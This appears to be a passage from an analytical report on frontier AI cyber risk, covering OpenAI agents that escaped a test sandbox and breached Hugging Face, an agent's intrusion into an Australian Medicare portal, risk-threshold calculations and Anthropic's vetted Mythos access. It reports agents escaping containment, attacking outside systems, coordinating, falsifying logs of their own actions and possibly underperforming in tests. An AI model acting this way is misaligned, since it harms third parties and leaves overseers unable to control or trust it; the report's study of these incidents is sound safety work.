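OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. But agents had already broken through in May and June, and the company restarted the tests after fixing only the weaknesses it had found. By 7 July it was assuming that the repaired sandbox would contain them.

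A rough calculation shows how quickly this assumption could distort a risk score. OpenAI has not published the main model's training compute, so the table uses Model X's figure of 3 × 10^26 operations. The autonomy value of 0.9 and the values for reach are invented.

| Situation | Reach | ECAR |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July, in a supposedly sealed environment | 0.01 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 July, with internet access | 0.20 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
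| 12 July, inside Hugging Face | 0.50 | 1.35 × 10^26 |

The score rises 50-fold in five days, although the model's training compute and autonomy stay the same. It passes Mehta's illustrative top-tier threshold of 5 × 10^25 on the first day. OpenAI would have had no reason to change the original figure until the alert on 19 July, 11 days after that figure stopped being accurate.

Allowing beforehand for a possible failure of isolation would not have helped much. If an assessor had assumed a 10% chance of an escape that raised reach to 0.50, average reach would have been 0.059 and the score 1.6 × 10^25, still well short of the top tier. A safer rule is to score a model as though isolation had failed, unless the developer can show that it would hold against that model. Mehta's practice of using the upper end of each range would have this effect, but only if the assessor treated isolation as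 uncertain.

### A badly built sandbox or a stronger model?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the attack on how OpenAI ran its tests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and the testing environment flawed and exploitable. On this view, any sufficiently strong software would have found the same gaps. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, similarly separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and argues that some 17,600 recorded actions do not amount to an AI going rogue.

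Plenty of evidence supports this. The package service was not designed to isolate its users from one another, and staff traced the alert to the June run but let it continue. The test also put agents under strong pressure. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later ran a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, its tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

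The other reading is that containment weakens as models become more capable, even when the developer makes no obvious mistake. The strongest evidence is the second escape. OpenAI had just rebuilt the service and fixed the known weaknesses, but within about a day of the restart the agents got back on the internet through flaws that the software's own developer didn't know about. OpenAI's settings also can't explain how the agents got through the defences of Hugging Face, a separate company with live systems.

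The agents' coordination was also new. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls thinking that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. The investigators then found large teams of agents that had divided up the work. At least 96 agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they make monitoring a less certain backup if a sandbox fails.

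Poor monitoring and slow escalation explain why the attack lasted so long, but not why a repaired environment failed again so soon. The second reading explains that more convincingly. Large software systems nearly always contain undiscovered flaws, so a sandbox's security depends partly on how good the model inside it is at finding them. The fact that a sandbox contained one model is weak evidence that it will contain the next, so a developer would need to repeat its containment tests whenever its models become more capable.

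Outsiders can't yet determine how much each cause contributed. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the compromise from their review. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records. The finding that ordinary product safeguards would have made a large difference therefore comes from OpenAI, which sells those products.

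### The Medicare portal breach

An earlier incident shows that an agent can break into a system without being given a hacking task. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the task was part of a capability evaluation. The agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

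There, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or personal information. The direct damage was therefore slight, but an unreleased model had entered a government system while doing desk research. Impossible hacking tasks can't explain that intrusion, although being denied access seems to have set off both incidents.

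OpenAI recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review that covered billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, about 12 weeks after the breach. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Australia's systems had also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's investigation would look into why.

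### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed four incidents involving its own agents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

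The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the claims. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The state also wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

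The new AI laws in California, New York and Illinois may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes an assessment that the break-in seemingly did not meet those states' thresholds for a reportable incident. California's SB 53 also sets no minimum standard for the safety practices that developers must disclose.

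### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

A week after the lawsuit, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over what to do with their strongest unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees questioned whether the companies could release these models safely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Anthropic's reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

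Withholding a model removes one large source of harm, because criminals outside the company can't use it unless they steal it. Other risks remain, and some may be greater inside the company than outside. Researchers often work with versions that have few or no guardrails, and Transformer points out that a malicious employee could use one of these to carry out a cyberattack or help steal the weights. An agent that escaped could also try to copy its own weights to a server the company doesn't control.

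Sabotage of research would be harder to spot. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. A model in that position could alter results or steer researchers towards dead ends, and they might mistake the damage for ordinary error. It could do this without hostile aims, simply by pursuing a narrow goal too hard.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares these dangers to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people who weren't on board. In AI testing, developers have to remove a model's refusals and filters to find out what it can do, so they depend most on containment when the model is new and they understand its abilities least.

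OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, an alert like the one in June might have stopped the run if OpenAI had classed it as that severe.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the companies are considering a compromise in which they would offer the strongest models through business, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing the models' full capabilities. This would limit what outsiders could do with the models, but the companies would still have to contain the unrestricted versions during testing.

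## Expected harm under different release conditions

A company choosing whether to release a model, restrict it or keep it internal needs an estimate of the harm each choice would allow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper from July 2026, offers one for cyberattacks. It first estimates how much more damage attackers would do in a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a hosted service. To estimate the harm under other release conditions, it then applies an exposure multiplier, which is the harm each condition allows relative to public access.

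The measure was meant to work across companies. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High against its cyber threshold and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's simulated corporate network but triggered nothing in Anthropic's scaling policy, which had no cyber threshold.

### From existing cybercrime to the harm AI adds

The calculation starts with the damage cybercrime already does, which *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates at about $500 billion a year. Individuals lose $200 billion, businesses bear another $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs, and the remaining $100 billion is spent on defence. Most of the estimate is scaled up from a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, so it is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

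*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides the $500 billion among ten attack routes and five tiers of attacker. Tier 1 covers low-skilled criminals who attack in bulk, and tier 5 covers state-level operators. It calculates the harm without AI for each route by multiplying attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

The phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 in damage per success, which gives $80 billion. It also assumes that public access to the model would lead to 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed. At $10,000 per success, the added harm would be $19.2 billion. The same steps give the rest of the table.

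| Tier | Attack route | Harm without AI ($ billion) | Extra attempts with AI | Their chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and account takeover | 80 | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | 19.2 |
| 1 | Common malware | 40 | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | 7.2 |
| 2 | Business email fraud | 85 | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | 15.0 |
| 2 | Ransomware against smaller firms | 55 | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | 8.25 |
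| 3 | Ransomware and network takeover at large firms | 100 | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | 12.0 |
| 3 | Data theft from large firms | 50 | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | 6.0 |
| 4 | Unknown flaws used against hardened organisations | 25 | 125 | 1% | $50 million | 0.06 |
| 4 | Attacks through suppliers | 35 | 35 | 1% | $500 million | 0.18 |
| 5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 18 | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | 0.01 |
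| 5 | Compromise of national systems | 12 | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | Under 0.01 |
| | Total | 500 | | | | 67.9 |

Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from tiers 1 and 2, which are mostly ordinary crime. Attacks on large firms, where Mythos Preview's ability to break through a network matters most, contribute $18 billion. If the model had no effect on those attacks, the total would still be $49.9 billion.

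Only the 60% chance of success for tier 3 comes directly from a test of the model. Mythos Preview completed the attack on AISI's network in six of ten attempts, but it started inside the network and faced no defenders. The paper also calculates an 8.4% chance by multiplying the probabilities of success at each phase of an attack, using figures from Barrett and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Starting inside the network explains only part of the gap, because leaving out the initial break-in raises the 8.4% to just 14%. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy. Using 8.4% instead of 60% would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

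Barrett and colleagues also chose the figures for the ten routes so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion. The share for ransomware looks much too high. In one scenario, they assume that a successful attack does $800,000 of damage and earns the criminals $165,000. They cite $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. If the same ratio of damage to earnings held everywhere, ransomware would cause about $4 billion in damage a year, but the two rows that include it come to $155 billion. Unreported payments and network takeovers without ransomware would have to account for a great deal of damage to explain the difference.

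The $500 billion includes $100 billion of defence spending, which the paper spreads across the routes as though successful attacks had caused it. Leaving it out would lower the added harm by a fifth, to about $54 billion. On the other hand, the formula counts only extra attempts, and existing criminals could use the model too. If everyone in tiers 1 to 3 achieved the success rates in the table, the attempts they already make would do a further $96.5 billion of damage.

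The authors also assume that AI gives defenders no benefit, although the same model could help firms find flaws and detect intrusions. They calculate that if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from tiers 1 and 2, about $18 billion would remain.

### Multipliers for each release condition

The exposure multiplier has five parts:

exposure multiplier = access × capability retained × volume × chance of avoiding detection + leakage

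Access is how easily a tier of attacker can get the model. Capability retained is how much of the model's ability remains after safeguards, and volume is how much work an attacker can get out of the model. Leakage covers insider misuse, stolen weights and similar ways of bypassing the controls. Each tier has its own multiplier, which applies to the added harm from that tier.

| Release condition | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Added harm per year |
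|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public hosted access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Hosted access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

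Vetting reduces exposure much more for tier 1 than for tier 5. The access factor is 0.01 for tier 1, assuming that low-skilled criminals rarely pass identity checks, and near 1 for tier 5, because state operators can pose as legitimate customers. About half of the expected harm under vetted access comes from tier 3, where $18 billion multiplied by 0.009 is $162 million.

None of these multipliers comes from measurement. The paper calls them uncited assumptions and proposes that auditors replace them with data on how often identity checks admit the wrong people, jailbreaks work and criminals take over customers' accounts. Some of that data may not be public.

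There are good reasons to give open weights a multiplier above 1. AISI points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use them, restore safeguards that users remove, or withdraw the model. But this doesn't explain why the multiplier should be exactly 2, or the same for every tier. A phishing gang that already has unrestricted hosted access might gain little from downloading the weights, whereas a spy agency might value working unobserved.

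The near-zero figure for internal use depends on very good security. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights and posts them online, where they cause a full year of damage. With a multiplier of 2 after the leak, the average multiplier would be 0.02 and the expected harm about $1.4 billion. For the expected harm to stay below $1 billion, the annual chance of such a leak would have to be under about 0.74%. The formula also includes only human attackers, so it would assign no harm to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

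### The reduction needed to stay under $1 billion

To find how far a developer must reduce exposure, the authors divide an acceptable amount of harm by the harm under public access:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 0.0147, or about 1.5%

The developer would therefore have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access. For a limit of $500 million, the multiplier would have to be about 0.74%. Dividing $1 billion by the rounded multiplier of 0.015 gives $66.7 billion, which differs slightly from the table's $67.9 billion because of rounding.

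Safety filters leave about 58% of the exposure, which is far above the limit. Vetted access leaves about 0.47%, which is below it, but would exceed the limit if the multipliers were 3.2 times as high. That margin is small given that nobody has measured the multipliers.

The result for public access is more robust. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the low end of the confidence interval, the model still adds $13.6 billion, and exposure must fall to 7.4% to meet the $1 billion limit. At the high end, $1 trillion, exposure must fall to 0.74%. The result is robust largely because the limit is so low. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that it is only about 0.2% of the baseline, so a fairly weak model could also exceed it.

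The prediction would also be hard to check after a release. An extra $67.9 billion would raise the cost of cybercrime by nearly 14%, but Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that data on losses are too incomplete to directly show gradual increases due to AI. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums.

### State hackers within the limit

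A single target for the overall multiplier does not show who still has access. Suppose a vetting scheme excludes everyone in tiers 1 to 3 but nobody in tiers 4 and 5. The remaining harm is $0.25 billion, an overall multiplier of about 0.4%, so the scheme meets the target even though every state hacker can use the model.

It passes because of an assumption that attempts by the top two tiers with the model's help succeed at most 1% of the time. The reasoning was that AI would attract less skilled people to difficult attacks, and most of them would fail. The assumption was reasonable for Mythos Preview but may already be out of date. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research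 systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

Zero Energy is easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had no security team responding to alarms, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Even so, given this result, a 1% chance of success against hardened targets looks low for the newest models. If attempts by tiers 4 and 5 succeeded between 10% and 20% of the time, the rate the paper assumes without AI, these tiers would add $3.6 billion under public access, and the scheme that let them all in would fail.

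The ten routes also don't include a self-spreading attack. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya, and identifies the main obstacle as developing exploits that spread through widely used software without anyone clicking anything. A high estimate of WannaCry's cost is $10 billion. If a model created a 10% annual chance of a worm that damaging, the expected harm from worms alone would reach the $1 billion limit.

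*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores" and notes that a risk need not have a single value. A regulator could set a separate limit for each tier, so that blocking millions of petty criminals would not offset giving access to a few very capable attackers.

### An annual total against a single-incident limit

The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, while the paper's $67.9 billion is the expected harm from millions of attempts over a year. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and describes the $1 billion figure as only a guide to scale.

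On the paper's figures, the model can exceed the annual limit 68 times over and still rarely cause an incident of the size the law describes. Only the two tier 5 routes average more than $1 billion in damage per success, and public access to the model would add about 0.0026 successes a year on those routes, or one every 380 years. Attacks through suppliers average $500 million and some could exceed $1 billion, but the model would add only about one every three years.

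A regulator has good reason to care about total annual harm, since a million small thefts do real damage. But it would need to decide how much is tolerable. An annual limit of $1 billion is far stricter than a limit of $1 billion per incident, and nothing in SB 53 supports the annual limit.

### A trigger based on completing an attack

The paper's proposed minimum trigger for stronger safeguards is a completed attack on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, within 100 million tokens. Evaluators would fix the token budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance. The paper does not use the dollar estimate to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

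The trigger is based on an observed change in what models can do. No model from before 2026 completed the attack, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both did. A regulator who chose a 5% success rate would have to defend that number, while the difference between no completions and some is harder to dispute. The estimate of harm helps explain why the change matters and which release conditions deserve scrutiny, but the trigger would stay the same even if every dollar figure were wrong. The trigger also avoids some disputes about test results. OpenAI reported two completions in ten for GPT-5.5 and AISI reported three, but both results meet the trigger.

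A single lucky run can set off the proposed trigger, even though the rule is meant to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the specified Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower end is zero only if the model never succeeds, so one success is always enough. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 45%. In ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 1% would have nearly a 10% chance of setting off the trigger, and one with a true rate of 5% would have a 60% chance of not setting it off.

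If the lower end had to exceed 5%, the trigger would require at least three successes in ten and would be more reliable, but someone would again have to justify a numerical threshold.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but did not complete the attack. A threshold based on completion would therefore separate two models with almost the same average because of a single run.

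By August, four public models without downloadable weights had also completed the attack, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The trigger therefore no longer gives early warning of what the best models can do, though it can still identify weaker models as they catch up. The paper anticipated a need for higher levels, covering models that can find unknown flaws by themselves and models that can break into hardened targets. A network like Zero Energy could be used to test for the second ability.

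The trigger measures capability, so it applies equally to a model that nobody outside the company can use. The exposure multiplier matters afterwards, when the developer has to show that its safeguards are strong enough. Outsiders can repeat the test on a simulated network, but they can't check the multiplier without the company's records. No existing body could enforce a trigger common to all companies, and SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework.

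### Why there is no biological threshold

An attempt to apply the same method to biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars, did not produce a threshold. Estimates for cybercrime could draw on breach reports, surveys and simulated networks. For biology, the number of sophisticated modern attacks is close to zero, nobody has observed a full attack of the kind being modeled, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

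The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each stage. AI helps most with information, especially during planning, while several later stages require materials and practical skill. If the overall chance is 1 in 10,000, raising the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100% only increases it to 1 in 5,000. But an attacker can get through some stages in more than one way, and a calculation that considers only one would underestimate the risk. If there are three independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 27%.

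No available biology test is equivalent to AISI's network for cyber. A suitable test would cover a whole attack, leave room for models to improve and have support from more than one organisation. The best models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with about 22% for experts, but the test covers only part of an attack. Models already score near the maximum on questions about planning, so those questions leave little room to measure improvement.

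Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model improves people's plans, come closest to covering the whole process, and no other company runs comparable ones. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. A model might also have detected the test and performed below its ability.

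The paper therefore describes only what a future trigger might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and their estimates would be used in many computer simulations. The trigger would apply if AI at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in more than a tenth of the simulations, with the gains concentrated in the stages that are hardest now. Experts haven't yet made these estimates, and laboratory automation could make the practical stages easier before they do.

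The scale of harm is also unsettled. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while some of the companies' thresholds concern attacks far worse than COVID-19. A threshold designed for the larger attacks could miss smaller ones that the law already covers. Nobody can yet calculate how tightly a developer should restrict a model with dangerous biological abilities, because that means dividing an acceptable limit on harm by the harm expected under public access, and there is no estimate of the expected harm.

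## Claude Mythos Preview and access limited to selected defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* later judged this kind of vetted access tight enough to keep expected harm under $1 billion a year.

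According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that software developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

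Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so it probably could not have removed them without making the model a worse programmer. The other option was to filter requests, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) concluded in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model of this kind, so Anthropic vetted the users instead.

### Who got access, and on what terms

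Anthropic named 12 launch partners: itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. All were to use it for defensive work on their own or open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

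In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among the new members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

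Access then widened quickly, with one interruption.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations become eligible |
| 9 June | Existing users get Mythos 5; the public gets Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after a US government order |
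| Late June | Organisations approved by the government get Mythos 5 back |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| August | Claude Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 6 October | Other organisations, and individuals, can apply for Mythos models through a verification programme |

Fable 5 came out a week after Anthropic said that it still lacked the safeguards needed for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 diverts certain cyber requests, which hinders defenders as well as attackers, so Anthropic still had to decide who should get Mythos 5.

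By December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offered Mythos models in three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. They need a paid subscription and government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access lets up to 75 approved users in an organisation do penetration testing. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers tests of systems such as power grids, and the US government helps review every application. Glasswing members moved into this top tier.

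All three tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Most users must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. A security company needs separate approval to use the model on a client's behalf, and it can't yet offer a product that lets clients prompt the model themselves.

### How the November study measured the effect

In June, the security expert Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) relies mostly on public records instead. Published software flaws normally receive an entry in an international list, with an identifier, a date and the name of the affected company. Mosk collected 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, and used other databases to find out who had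 discovered them and whether attackers had exploited them.

The main analysis covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. It compares 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of them could have gained access. A second comparison uses 26 large non-Chinese firms but stops in May 2026, because some of them may have gained access in June. A third adds nine Russian firms, which barely changes the result.

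In simplified form, Mosk estimates:

log(1 + flaws published) = firm's usual level + level for that month + β × access

The first two terms remove lasting differences between firms and changes that affected every firm in a given month. The coefficient β measures the extra growth at firms with access. Compared with the Chinese firms, β is 0.784 (standard error 0.206), so publications were about 2.2 times as high as they would otherwise have been. The table converts this and other estimates into percentages, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

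| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | Chinese firms | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| High-impact flaws | Chinese firms | +151% | +66% to +278% |
| Flaws exploitable remotely without an account | Chinese firms | +111% | +46% to +205% |
| All flaws, allowing for the partners' earlier growth | Chinese firms, from January 2024 | +99% | +32% to +199% |
| All flaws | 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
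| All flaws, with a false launch date a year earlier | Chinese firms | −3% | −21% to +18% |

The first estimate amounts to about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Standard errors can be too small when only 13 firms receive a treatment, so Mosk also ran a test that uses the variation among those firms. It gave a p-value of 0.002. Leaving out any one firm did not overturn the result.

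### Whether selection explains the result

Anthropic chose large American companies whose software matters to many others, and these companies might have been about to publish more flaws anyway. Mosk found no statistically significant difference in growth between the two groups in the months before access, and no effect from the false launch date. The partners' publications had been growing somewhat faster than the Chinese firms' since 2024, but after allowing for that, the estimated effect of access is still a doubling in publications.

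These checks address differences that existed before the launch, but they help less with other changes that affected American firms at about the same time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and Anthropic released two new Opus models before June. American firms could use all three, but Chinese firms could not. Mosk allowed for a separate shift at the partner firms from February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and the effect remained. That check can't isolate the effect of models released after the launch, so the comparison with Chinese firms probably also measures some of the benefit of other American models.

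The large non-Chinese firms are a better comparison in this respect, but the estimate using them is only 40%, with an interval that includes zero, partly because it covers just two months after the launch. The partners' lead over the Chinese firms was also modest in those months, at about 27% and then 68%. Some of the 26 firms may also have been among the roughly 40 unnamed organisations that had the model from April, which would make its effect look smaller.

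Records of who found each flaw provide more direct evidence. Before getting access, the average partner published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards, it published 32. But flaws found by staff account for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other companies with access, but many presumably used public AI models.

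Established outside researchers shifted from the partners' code to other companies' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers and estimated that, after the launch, someone who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there (with an interval of 7% to 80%) and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Some of the decline may have started before the launch, but the shift suggests that companies outside Glasswing also benefited.

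### More flaws fixed, but no measured fall in attacks

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so a surge in publications could have helped them. Mosk found no sign of this. Compared with Chinese firms, the share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.92 percentage points, from 1.4%. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the share exploited within three months fell by 1.24 points, from 1.9%. The three-month result for the comparison with Chinese firms and the one-month result for the comparison with large non-Chinese firms were not statistically significant, and Mosk treats the decline as suggestive.

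The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall just because firms publish more flaws. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. With that number constant, the share exploited would fall from 1.7% to 0.8% if the firms went from publishing 377 flaws a month to 845. The data rule out a doubling in the number exploited, but not a moderate rise or fall.

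Access therefore seems to have helped companies find and fix flaws that attackers weren't yet using. Attackers might have found some of these flaws later, which would make the fixes valuable, but the study doesn't show how many. Many of the attacks in the study used flaws attackers had discovered before April. The study also has no data on whether customers installed the fixes.

Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access does not show how limited access compares with a public release. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, firms outside the programme might have found more flaws, but so might criminals. The case for restricting the model depends on which effect would have been larger.

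### Wider vetting and differential access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before giving them less restricted models. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies thousands of users, while Glasswing had about 200 members in June. Approving more users extends access to independent researchers and small teams, but it also gives bad actors more chances to get in. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is about 18% with 200 users and over 99% with 5,000. The harm also depends on how quickly the company notices the abuse and closes the account. Anthropic's October programme moved closer to OpenAI's approach.

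Both companies' programmes resemble differential access, a 2025 proposal for releasing AI with strong cyber abilities in ways that favour defenders. Under the proposal, a developer would assess the model, decide which security problem to work on, and choose defenders based on how much depends on them and how safely they could use the model. The developer would then promote the use of a low-risk model, manage access to a riskier one, or deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders.

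This approach considers what each group needs as well as what the model can do. A model that is good at finding flaws would go first to software makers, while one that is good at spotting intruders might go to a national incident response team. But the first step still uses capability as a stand-in for risk. It rates a model from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The highest score in any area guides the restrictions, so a model rated 2 for most tasks and 5 for one is treated as a 5. The proposal uses capability for a practical reason, since a full estimate of risk would have to model how attackers and defenders would each adopt the system.

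The method can make the defenders with the greatest need wait longest. A water company may be critical to a city yet have too few security staff to protect access to a powerful model. Under the proposal, someone else would run the model for such organisations and test their defences as a service. Anthropic offers a limited version of this through Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5 to scan code that a customer owns and returns findings "without exposing the model itself", as the company told SecurityWeek.

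### Defenders left out

Gorsky (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* that Africa is exposed in this way. No African government, network operator or university is among Glasswing's publicly known members. None of the launch partners is African, but some of the organisations that joined in June could be, since Anthropic did not publish their names.

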